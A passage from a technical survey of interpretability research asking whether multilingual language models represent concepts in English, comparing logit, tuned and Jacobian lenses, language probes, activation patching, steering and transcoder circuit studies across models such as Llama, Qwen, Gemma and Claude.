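2. For *t* and every later position *t′*, compute the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in coordinate *i* of the final hidden state at *t′* per unit of change in coordinate *j* of the hidden state at *t*.
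3. Average these matrices over all positions and many texts.

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad P_\ell^{\text{Jacobian}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average removes effects specific to one text. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words that a hidden state tends to make the model write at some point, not only as the next word. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

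The Jacobian lens still produces a list of nearest tokens. Ignoring normalisation, $u_t \cdot (J_\ell h) = (J_\ell^\top u_t)\cdot h$, so the lens in effect gives each token a new vector, $J_\ell^\top u_t$, and ranks tokens by their dot product with the hidden state $h$. These vectors depend on the sample of text.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require the model to work out an intermediate concept. On one prompt, the intermediate concept was Mars and the answer was "red". The Jacobian lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave *red* from 38% of the way through the model. A tuned lens could hide an English intermediate word in the same way, which is why the Llama 2 study of French-to-Chinese translation did not use one.

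In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its better predictions came almost entirely from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every hidden state. If the sample text were mostly English, this vector could favour English tokens regardless of the prompt.

The Jacobian lens found the intermediate concept more often than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was substantial on the multilingual set. But if the expected concepts on that set were English words, as in the published example below, the comparison would favour a lens that shows English.

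### English tokens on a Chinese prompt

In the published example, Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big") when asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens shows *big* and *bigger* along with the Chinese answer, and the word *Chinese* also appears.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the hidden state's components along the lens vectors for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, leaving the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its intermediate layers and separately represents the language it should translate into. They also describe the result more cautiously, as consistent with a shared representation aligned with English.

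The exchange shows that the model uses these directions, but it doesn't show that they are English. If the lens vectors for *big* and 大 share a component for the concept, exchanging *big* for *long* would change that component too, and the Chinese answer would change as a result. Repeating the exchange with the vectors for 大 and 长 would help show whether the English vectors have any special role.

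Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the word *Chinese* tells the model which language to write. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the lens vector for *Spanish* with the one for *French*. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages. The name of a language can therefore appear in the lens without controlling the language of the output.

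The Jacobian lens also sometimes returns non-English tokens. For a learned feature that represents numerical limits, the top tokens include *limits*, *Limit* and *lím*. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens returned *fake*, *fraud* and the Chinese character for "fake".

In a third case, two reading methods gave different answers. A user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to an earlier analysis using a tool that describes hidden states in sentences, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. An AI auditor using the Jacobian lens found no specifically Russian tokens at those positions, only what it called "generic multilingual concept translations". It is unclear which reading is right, because the benchmark took the sentence-based tool's results as its standard.

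All these lists also describe only part of each hidden state. Small combinations of Jacobian lens vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's hidden states. This part is important for reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the part of a concept's representation that lens vectors could express, the answer changed as expected on 61% of 90 two-step questions, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest. But an English token list doesn't show what language, if any, the rest of the hidden state resembles.

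### The same hidden state with a different fitting text

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the text used to fit a lens affects the reading. It applies two Jacobian lenses to the same hidden states, one computed from 100 English web texts and the other from 100 Chinese ones. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave *London* and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 ("London").

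They repeated the comparison on 80 prompts, at four layers each in Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. For Ministral, they also fitted each lens again on another 100 texts in the same language. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four layers:

| Lenses compared | Model | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese Jacobian | Qwen | 51–80% |
| English and German Jacobian | Qwen | 29–80% |
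| English and Chinese ridge | Qwen | 24–94% |
| English Jacobian and English ridge | Qwen | 49–92% |
| English and Chinese Jacobian | Ministral | 64–100% |
| Two English Jacobian | Ministral | 1–8% |
| Two Chinese Jacobian | Ministral | 2–10% |

(The ridge lens uses a linear regression and is related to the tuned lens.)

He and colleagues call this dependence *corpus conditionality*. The low rates for the Ministral refits show that the dependence is far larger than the random variation between samples. There were no such refits for Qwen, but using 300 texts instead of 100 hardly changed the difference between English and Chinese. The German result, which excludes words that look alike in the two languages, shows that the dependence doesn't require a difference in script. English and Chinese web pages presumably differ in subject matter too, so language may not account for the whole effect.

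The apparent language of a reading can also change with the lens. For each of the 80 Qwen prompts, He and colleagues found the most frequent script among the top tokens across layers. On 39 prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This difference was less common with 300 texts, and it didn't occur when the expected answer was a number or a name that both languages write the same way.

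This undermines any inference from English tokens alone that a model computes in English, but it doesn't show that the reading of the antonym prompt was wrong. He and colleagues did not test Claude, and the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text, also gave *big* or *large* on that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that changing the number of texts, or which positions counted towards the average, had little effect on the quality of the lens. But two lenses could recover concepts equally well and still produce tokens in different languages.

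### How an average over English text can favour English words

The earlier toy example shows how this might happen. It used *c* for the concept of a flower, *e* for English, *z* for Chinese and *o* for everything else. The token "flower" was 0.8*c* + 0.6*e*, 花 was 0.6*c* + 0.8*z* and "table" was 0.6*e* + 0.8*o*.

Suppose the hidden state at some layer is just *c*, with no language component. In English text, the later layers preserve *c* and add 0.5*e* to it, because the model is about to write English. In Chinese text, they add 0.5*z* instead. A Jacobian lens fitted on English then maps *c* to *c* + 0.5*e*, and one fitted on Chinese maps it to *c* + 0.5*z*. The scores are:

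| Text used to fit the lens | flower | 花 | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half English, half Chinese | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The hidden state is the same in every row and has no component for either language, yet the top token changes from "flower" to 花. Even a balanced sample doesn't make the result neutral, because "flower" has the larger concept component.

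The concept always contributes 0.8 to the score of "flower" and 0.6 to the score of 花. With either the English or the Chinese lens, it contributes more to the top token's score than any other component. Breaking the scores into components would therefore show that the two readings share the concept.

### Splitting token rows into shared features

He and colleagues do this by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on hidden states. They subtract the average row $\mu$ from every row, rescale the results to the same length for training, and learn a dictionary of directions $d_i$ that can rebuild them. Each row then has the form

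$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i + r_t$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the amount of feature *i* in token *t*, and $r_t$ is whatever the dictionary misses. Each row can use at most 128 features in the main Qwen dictionary and 256 in the Ministral one.

If *x* is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, a token's score splits in the same way:

$$u_t \cdot x = \mu\cdot x + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(d_i\cdot x) + r_t\cdot x$$

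The product $z_{t,i}(d_i\cdot x)$ is feature $i$'s contribution to the score. The *dominant feature* is the one whose contribution has the largest absolute value.

The English word "bug" shows why this is useful. It has one row for both its insect sense and its software sense. In Qwen3.5-2B, features related to insects contribute more to its score in a sentence about a crawling creature, while features for defects and crashes contribute more in a sentence about programming. Some of these features also have multilingual token lists:

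| Feature | Tokens that use it most |
|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | *mosquito*, *insect*, *malaria*, and "mosquito" in Chinese and Vietnamese |
| Bees | *bee*, *hive*, *honey*, and "bee" in Chinese |
| Defects | *defect*, *flaw*, *fault*, and "defect" in Chinese and Russian |

These lists come from a recent model's output table alone, without any prompt, so they show that translations share directions in that table. A simpler search for the rows nearest to the difference between "bug" and "insect" also finds the Chinese word for "insect", although most of the top entries are variants such as *Bug* and *bugs*.

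The features describe the scores fairly well. When He and colleagues tested them on 8,009 differences between token scores in six models, the median relative error was 10%. They also used eight features per sense to distinguish the meanings of 20 ambiguous words. Balanced accuracy on new sentences was 90% in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when they selected the features with shuffled labels.

Retraining can change a dictionary's groupings, though. In Qwen3.5-2B, a retrained dictionary recovered only 72–75% of the tokens that two earlier ones had both grouped with the same word. The training also uses English passages. Half of the sampled rows are weighted by how often the model ranks their tokens highly on English passages, and an extra penalty keeps the top scores on such passages accurate. The features may therefore describe English rows better than Chinese ones, but this can't explain why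 the English and Chinese lenses differ, since both use the same dictionary.

### *London* and 伦敦

The Chinese prompt in the London example means "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". The two lenses turn one hidden state *h* into two vectors, $x_{\text{EN}}$ and $x_{\text{ZH}}$. Feature 23180, with direction $d_f$, contributes

$$z_{\text{London},f}\,(d_f\cdot x_{\text{EN}}) \quad\text{to } \textit{London}, \qquad z_{\text{伦敦},f}\,(d_f\cdot x_{\text{ZH}}) \quad\text{to 伦敦}.$$

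In each case this is the largest contribution to the top token's score. The top tokens differ because the two rows also contain other features, which the two lenses weight differently. The concept axis *c* had the same role in the toy example, where *e* and *z* determined whether "flower" or 花 ranked first.

At this layer, the top tokens differed on 51% of the 80 Qwen prompts, while the dominant feature was the same on 75%. These groups must overlap by at least 26% of all prompts, so the dominant feature was the same in at least half of the cases where the top tokens differed. Across all the layers tested, it was the same in 44% of such cases in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral.

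A shared dominant feature may not represent the exact concept. When Ministral predicts "Paris", separate features for France, major cities and the spelling *par* all support the prediction. The major-city feature is among the three strongest in the rows for 16 of 19 cities. A match on that feature would show that both lenses had detected a city, but not which one.

He and colleagues therefore also compared complete lists of contributions. The average cosine between the English and Chinese lenses' lists was about 0.70 in both models, and it remained above 0.50 without the dominant features. For different concepts from the same kind of task, it was below 0.10. This is good evidence that the overlap usually reflects a particular concept and not just its category. The lists from two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language had a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99, so changing the language still changed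 the lists considerably.

More than half of the Qwen cases with different top tokens remain unexplained, because their dominant features differed too. Agreement was especially low at layer 21, the earliest layer tested in Qwen, where the dominant features matched on only 26% of prompts. The lenses may be less accurate there, or they may pick out different information from the same hidden state.

A match is also limited evidence of how the model reached its answer. If *London* and 伦敦 share a feature in the output table, two lenses that return these tokens will often match on that feature regardless. He et al. removed features from the vector *x* and found that scores fell roughly as predicted from the features' contributions, but removing them there affects only the final scoring. They suggest activation patching to test whether the layers that write these shared features help cause equivalent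 answers in different languages.

The two readings are therefore better evidence for a shared concept than for the model computing in English or Chinese. In related work, He and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the unembedding rows of several training checkpoints, which lets them study how the rows develop during training.

### A Chinese word in an English sentence

The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, but it can also return words in an unexpected language. He et al. applied it to the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". At the second "it", the top token at layer 18 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B was 最差 (Chinese for "worst"). One layer earlier, it was 也是中国 ("is also China").

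For the Dickens text, the lens gave 最差 ("worst") in Qwen. The token's score comes from one group of features for superlatives and another for "bad". In Ministral, the lens gave the English word "worst", with the same two kinds of features behind it. The meaning was similar in both models, but the nearest token was in a different language, so the Chinese token may not mean that Qwen processes the text in Chinese.

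Ministral also gave the German fragment *einf*, presumably from *einfach* ("simple"), for an English sentence about a simple network design. At a later layer, it gave "straightforward" for the same position. Features for simplicity supported both tokens. Here, too, translating the token is more informative than counting it as German.

### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether different probes assign the same latent language to a hidden state. They compared the raw logit lens and the tuned lens with a probe that doesn't use the vocabulary, across up to 12 models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 27 languages.

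This third probe is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer, they collected hidden states from text in each language and fitted one bell-shaped distribution per language, with a centre $m_L$ and a spread $S_L$. The probability of language *L* for a new hidden state *h* is then

$$q(L) = \frac{\pi_L\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,m_L,S_L)}{\sum_K \pi_K\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,m_K,S_K)}$$

where $\pi_L$ is the overall weight of each language. The probe thus measures whether *h* resembles the hidden states that text in a given language usually produces.

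The lens experiments began with translation prompts that had known answers and scored each language by its possible first tokens, as in the Llama 2 study. They also tracked English, which was neither the source nor the target language. Llama-2-7B again often gave English answers a high probability. Aya-23-8B did so less, and the still more multilingual Apertus-8B did so least.

They then turned to open-ended text. At the midpoint of non-English exam questions, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers' predictions and ran a language identifier on them. The probes now gave clearly different results:

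| Probe | What it measures | Result on non-English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Which tokens score highest now | Much more English |
| Tuned lens | Which tokens a fitted map predicts for the output | Mostly the question's language |
| Gaussian mixture | Which language's hidden states look most similar | Less English, more of the question's language |

The raw lens and the mixture differed most in the third quarter of the layers. The difference was especially clear in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still showed a lot of English while the mixture already favoured the question's language.

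However, the mixture still showed a temporary but pronounced shift towards English in Aya-23, and shifts towards both English and other languages in Llama-2. In Apertus, almost all such shifts were towards languages other than English. Since this probe doesn't use the unembedding matrix, the English signal in Aya-23 and Llama-2 can't come entirely from the position of English tokens.

### Why the raw lens favours English

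Bayazit and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each probe uses. The raw lens depends on which words are easy to decode through the unembedding matrix, and English words remain easy to decode even when the hidden state looks more like another language. Open-ended prompts strengthen this effect because any English continuation counts, not just a translation of a known answer.

The toy example can produce the same disagreement. The hidden state *c* + 0.2*z* contains the concept of a flower and a small Chinese component. It scores 0.80 for "flower" and 0.76 for 花, so the logit lens returns the English word. If hidden states from Chinese text are centred on 0.2*z* and those from English text on 0.2*e*, with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each language axis, a mixture with equal weights favours Chinese by about 55 to 1. The mixture detects the trace of the input language, which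 is too small to change the word that the lens ranks nearest to the concept.

The other two probes have their own biases. The tuned lens may replace an intermediate language with the output language. The mixture learns from the input language, which a hidden state can preserve even after the model has converted the meaning into another form. In these exam questions, the text before and after the midpoint is in the same language, so both biases push the results towards that language. The agreement between the two probes is therefore weak evidence that the raw lens is wrong.

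The choice of candidate languages also affects the result. With 21 languages instead of 9, the leading language generally had a lower probability and more often differed from the prompt's language. The subject of the exam questions made less difference. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions caused little systematic shift towards English, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected a shift because instruction data is often less multilingual.

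Differences between the probes persisted throughout training. In OLMo-2-7B, an English-centred model, the mixture separated languages clearly from the earliest checkpoint, while the lens took another 20–30% of training to settle on a leading language. In Apertus-8B, both probes changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training. The two probes seldom gave the same leading language for a given prompt in either model, especially in Apertus. Apertus's averages on the exam questions had looked fairly similar for the two probes, so similar averages don't mean that probes agree on individual prompts.

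Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. A language identifier for ordinary text can be checked against sentences whose language is known, but hidden states have no such labels. Labelling them by input language would favour the mixture, and labelling them by output language would favour the tuned lens. The researchers consider it possible that no probe reflects the model's computation well. They also did not test interventions, whose results might agree with one of the probes or reveal something that none of them detects.

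## Evidence from interventions on concepts and output language

A neighbour list shows which tokens lie near a vector, but not whether the model uses that vector in the same way in every language. The safety direction in Gemma 3 12B has Chinese and Kannada words for lowering among its nearest tokens, yet it might affect only how the model handles English text. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change a hidden state while the model runs and record how the output changes. If the same change has the same effect on English, Chinese and Kannada prompts, the model uses the vector in the same way in all three languages.

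There are two common kinds of intervention. Steering adds a vector *v* with some strength α, while activation patching overwrites a hidden state with one from another run:

$$\text{steering: } h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h_{\ell,i} + \alpha v, \qquad \text{patching: } h^{\text{target}}_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,j}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, and *i* and *j* are token positions. The remaining layers then run as usual. Patching copies the whole hidden state, so researchers can use it without first finding a concept direction, but they need further experiments to establish which part of the state caused the effect.

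### Moving hidden states between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B handles a concept separately from the language expressing it. They paired translation prompts that differed in concept, input language and output language. In one example, the source prompt is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt starts with five worked examples and ends with the quotation mark that opens the answer.

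They copied the hidden state at that quotation mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. These were the most probable answers, based on 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target prompt) | Chinese (target prompt) |
| 12 to about 16 | *limone* | lemon (target prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |
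| about 16 to 31 | *libro* | book (source prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |

The answer *limone* is correct for neither prompt. Getting this answer means that by layer 12 the last position holds the instruction to write Italian, but not yet the word to translate. The model then gets the concept from earlier positions, which still belong to the lemon prompt. From about layer 16 the last position holds the concept too, so the patch also transfers "book".

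Before layer 12, the last position seems to hold nothing specific to the translation task. Patching it at those layers did no harm, even when the patch came from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages.

This order may not hold generally. The *limone* stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together in those models. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

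The experiment shows that a patch can change the output language without changing the concept. But the result is consistent with two accounts of how the model represents the concept. The model may have one representation of "lemon" for all languages, which later layers express in the output language. Or it may have a specifically French representation of "lemon", which later layers translate into the output language.

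### Averaging a concept over languages

To separate these accounts, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced the hidden states there from a chosen layer onwards. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book" on the target prompt, as long as the patch started no later than layer 15. After that layer, the concept has already reached the position where the model produces the answer. Both accounts predict this result.

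They then patched in an average. They took "book" from five source prompts whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and whose output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each hidden state is a shared concept *c* plus a language part $l_i$, the average is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c + l_i) = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i$$

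If the languages share a concept vector, averaging over five of them keeps that vector at full length, while language parts that are perpendicular and equally long shrink to $1/\sqrt5$, or 45%, of their former length. But if every language has its own vector for "book", the average contains only a fifth of each. A mechanism for translating from German would then receive a weak German signal mixed with four others, and the answer should get worse.

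The probability of the correct Chinese word went up when the researchers averaged across languages. It did not go up when they averaged over five different sets of examples for a single language pair, so the gain came from combining languages. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, and compared it to a majority vote.

This is the best evidence for shared concepts from these experiments, but it isn't conclusive. If later layers responded in exact proportion to each signal, five weak translations of "book" would add up to one strong one, and language-bound concepts could produce the same result. Real layers are not linear, so such a sum is unlikely. Chinese was also both an input language and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself.

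A further experiment avoids the second problem. The target prompt listed words with their dictionary definitions, and the researchers patched an averaged concept into the last word, which the model then had to define. For French definitions, the source prompts translated from English into Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, so they contained no French. On an automatic measure of similarity, the resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those from an ordinary prompt, or closer. Averaging over several languages again worked slightly better than using a single language.

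### Steering with English and non-English vectors

Patching copies a whole hidden state. Steering tests a single direction, which makes it closer to the question of what a neighbour list describes.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a sentiment vector by subtracting the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" at layer 17 of Llama 3. They multiplied it by 5 and added it at the start of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts, which the model then continued. For comparison, they built vectors from the Spanish words *Bueno* and *Malo* and the Chinese words 好 and 坏. The English vector changed the sentiment about as well as the vector from the text's own language, and sometimes better, usually with no significant loss of fluency.

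Llama 2 gave similar results, with one exception. Steering Chinese text in one direction with the Chinese pair raised average perplexity, a measure of disfluency, to 546, compared with 14 for the English pair. The ten runs varied so widely that a single failed run may account for most of the difference.

Their experiments on arithmetic and code have clearer effect sizes:

- **Arithmetic:** For 846 sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector built from English phrases about the numbers. It was meant to make the model write 2 instead of 3. At the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then made up the difference, as in "4=1+2+1", in over 90% of cases.
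- **Code:** For 159 calls to Python's *range* function with one argument, they added the difference between the unembedding rows for "start" and "end". Llama 2 then wrote the version with two arguments in up to 67% of cases.

The code experiment is relevant to neighbour lists because it took its vector directly from the rows of two English tokens. Those rows had a predictable effect at layer 17, long before the output step where the model uses them.

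Wu and colleagues also found that a model can represent different languages in a shared space without the nearest tokens being readable. In BLOOM, the hidden states for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, but in the middle layers the logit lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning.

Schut and colleagues compared steering languages on a larger scale in the four models they had studied with the logit lens. They chose 72 words, including "animal", "money" and "thermodynamics", and collected ten sentences for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They used these sentences to build a topic vector for each word in each language. A separate language vector, such as Dutch minus English, kept the output in the intended language. They counted steering as successful if the continuation contained the chosen word and did not collapse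 into stuttering.

English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors built from the output language. They also worked across the widest range of layers. Schut and colleagues conclude that the concept space isn't universal, because if it were, vectors from every language should work equally well.

### What an advantage for English vectors shows

That argument depends on the vectors being equally good estimates of the concept in every language, which is doubtful. English words in the test averaged 1.39 tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, while the averages for the other languages were 1.80 to 2.12. In Mixtral, English words averaged 1.31 tokens and Mandarin words 3.52, and every Mandarin word had at least two. When a word has several tokens, its meaning may spread over several positions, which could make its vector noisier. The models were also trained on far more English, so they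 may represent English sentences more precisely.

A small calculation shows how this could produce the result. The topic vectors for one word had a cosine of about 0.8 between languages. Suppose the true concept direction *c* has length 1 and contains no language at all. The English vector is *c* plus an unrelated part of length 0.3, and the Dutch vector is *c* plus a different unrelated part of length 0.66. If all these parts are perpendicular, then

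$$\cos(\text{English}, \text{Dutch}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}\,\sqrt{1+0.66^2}} \approx 0.80$$

This matches the observed similarity. But the English vector has a cosine of 0.96 with *c* and the Dutch vector only 0.83, so English would steer better even if the model's concepts were entirely language-neutral. Repeating the comparison with single-token words in both languages, and with more sentences for Dutch, would show how much of English's advantage remains.

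English vectors work in Dutch text, which is evidence against fully separate concepts for each language. If the concepts were separate, an English vector should have little effect on the choice of a Dutch word. This result doesn't settle whether the part the languages share is English.

Schut and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why they disagree with Dumas and colleagues. A model may encode a shared concept but not use it when it writes, or single-word translation, which has one correct answer, may differ too much from open-ended text. Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages. The models mostly stayed accurate but tended to answer in English. That could mean that their concepts are English, or only that English is their default output language.

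### The circuit for "the opposite of small"

In 2025, researchers followed this computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed the same sentence, "The opposite of 'small' is", in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the model's MLP sublayers add to the hidden state:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}$$

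Each feature in $z_\ell$ reads from layer $\ell$ and can contribute to the MLP output $\hat m_{\ell'}$ at that layer and every later one. This lets researchers graph which features affect which others, then test the graph by changing the features.

The graphs for the three languages had a similar structure. Some features represented the task of finding an antonym, others the idea of smallness, and a third group the language of the text. The researchers could replace each of these separately:

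| Features removed | Features inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The same answer in the new language |

The antonym and smallness features were largely the same in each language. Of 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts. Their importance varied more, and only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker features. The synonym edit needed six times the normal activation, so the graphs probably leave out part of the mechanism.

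English had a special role at the output. The shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to *big* and *large* than to their translations, and output in other languages relied more on additional features for saying a word in that language. As in the toy example, a logit lens applied to such a feature would return English words even though the feature is active in all three languages.

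The overlap extended beyond antonyms to paragraphs and their translations, which shared the most features in the middle layers and the fewest in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

### Shared features without English

If shared features arise because models tie every other language to English, a model trained without English shouldn't have them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests this with small models trained from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English in the training data ranged from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages had equal shares. One further model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

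The study used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages. In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not show it, so the pattern seems to require some depth.

When the training text included English, the overlap between the language-specific features of English and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. So the shared middle layers don't depend on English, but a dominant language can change what they contain.

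The study also changed the output language by switching off late features for one language and adding those for another. This made words in the new language much more likely, although getting the right word usually took further changes or a search for the best intervention strength. English had fewer features that were active on most of its text, which is again consistent with English being a default language that needs less marking.

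These models have at most 178 million parameters. The study found a similar pattern of entropy in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model is also small by current standards.

### When English and other languages take effect

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, mapped where patches affect language and content in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They used sentences that the model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but poorly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

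To test whether an effect depended on the sentence, they also tried three alternatives. The table shows how many chrF++ points closer each patch brought the output to the correct English translation, in runs where the model was supposed to write another language. chrF++ is a measure similar to BLEU.

| What they inserted | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State for the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
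| State for a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state from successful runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Average difference, added to the existing state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The effects of all four interventions increase sharply between layers 15 and 16. Since even intervening with the wrong sentence works, the effect at layer 16 must come from a general signal to write English. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair of translation directions.

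The effect on content appeared one layer later. In runs that shared a target language, the state for the correct sentence improved the score by 1.8 points at layer 17, and the state for a wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy was 22% when the matching state was patched in at layer 16 and 71% when it was patched in at layer 17. Patching in a state for another question left accuracy near chance.

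Switches between two languages other than English mostly didn't happen until layers 22 to 24, and they worked less often. Patches turned Khmer output into Chinese in 44% of cases, but Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish in only 12% and Ukrainian into Russian in only 8%. The last two pairs, which are closely related, separated at layer 24, although so few outputs switched that the exact layer is uncertain. Qian and Scherrer group English with other well-resourced languages in Latin script, but the evidence for an early switch comes mainly from English.

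The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Content | Closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the changes were more gradual, and the choice of sentence already made a small difference at layer 13.

These results seem to conflict with the *limone* experiment, where a patch could select Italian before the concept arrived, but the two experiments measured different things. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the first token of a one-word answer, whereas Qian and Scherrer judged whole sentences after changing a single position. The model could start a sentence in the new language and then return to the original one, because the prompt still names the original language. If so, information about the output language may be available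 early but determine the language of a full sentence only later.

### Why this complicates English tokens in the middle layers

If a logit lens returns "flower" at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B while the model is translating into Chinese, the model does not necessarily represent the concept in English. The word could be in English because an English default is already present and the Chinese signal has yet to take effect.

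The toy example makes the difference visible. With an English default, the hidden state is *c* + *e*, and it becomes *c* + *z* once Chinese takes over:

| Hidden state | flower | 花 | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* + *e* | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *c* + *z* | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The top token changes from English to Chinese even though the concept *c* stays the same. This would also explain the cluster of English tokens in the Llama 2 study.

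The distinction matters less for concept directions computed by subtraction. The English signal at layer 16 was nearly the same for every sentence, so taking the difference between two sets of texts at the same layer and position should remove most of it. A logit-lens reading of a single hidden state involves no subtraction, so the signal remains.

The word "default" goes slightly further than the patching results. The inserted states came from runs that were meant to write English, so the experiment shows when an instruction to write English takes effect. It doesn't directly show that a run meant to write Chinese also contains an English signal at layer 16. A logit-lens check without intervention supports the same order, but that method is itself biased towards English.

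Qian and Scherrer also found that how easily a signal can be read is a poor guide to its effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind the switch to English. The best 50 features accounted for only about half of the direction at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13. When they added or removed selected features, at most 5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76 to 97% when they patched in full hidden states. For related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian, the features accounted for over 90% of the direction at layers 24 and 25, but changing them had almost no effect.

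One reason may be that the study changed only the last position of the prompt. The choice between Ukrainian and Russian could depend on other positions, or on several layers at once. Whatever the reason, adding a direction may not make the model write Russian, even when the tokens nearest to it are clearly Russian.

### Beyond common nouns

Most of the evidence for shared concepts comes from easy cases. Dumas and colleagues used words for things one can draw, such as "book" and "lemon", which have close equivalents in most languages. They acknowledge that more complex concepts may behave differently, and mention an untested example, *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

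Abstractness alone may not be the main difficulty. The sentiment vectors from "Good" and "Bad" worked across languages, and in Peng and Søgaard's alignment study, abstract nouns matched better than physical ones in BLOOMZ, probably because the abstract nouns are more common. For grammar, *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese models on two tasks and finds signs that a shared circuit handles grammatical processes common to both languages. But words like determiners seem less shared, since their circuits stayed mostly language-specific in the small models trained from scratch. This fits the logit-lens results for articles.

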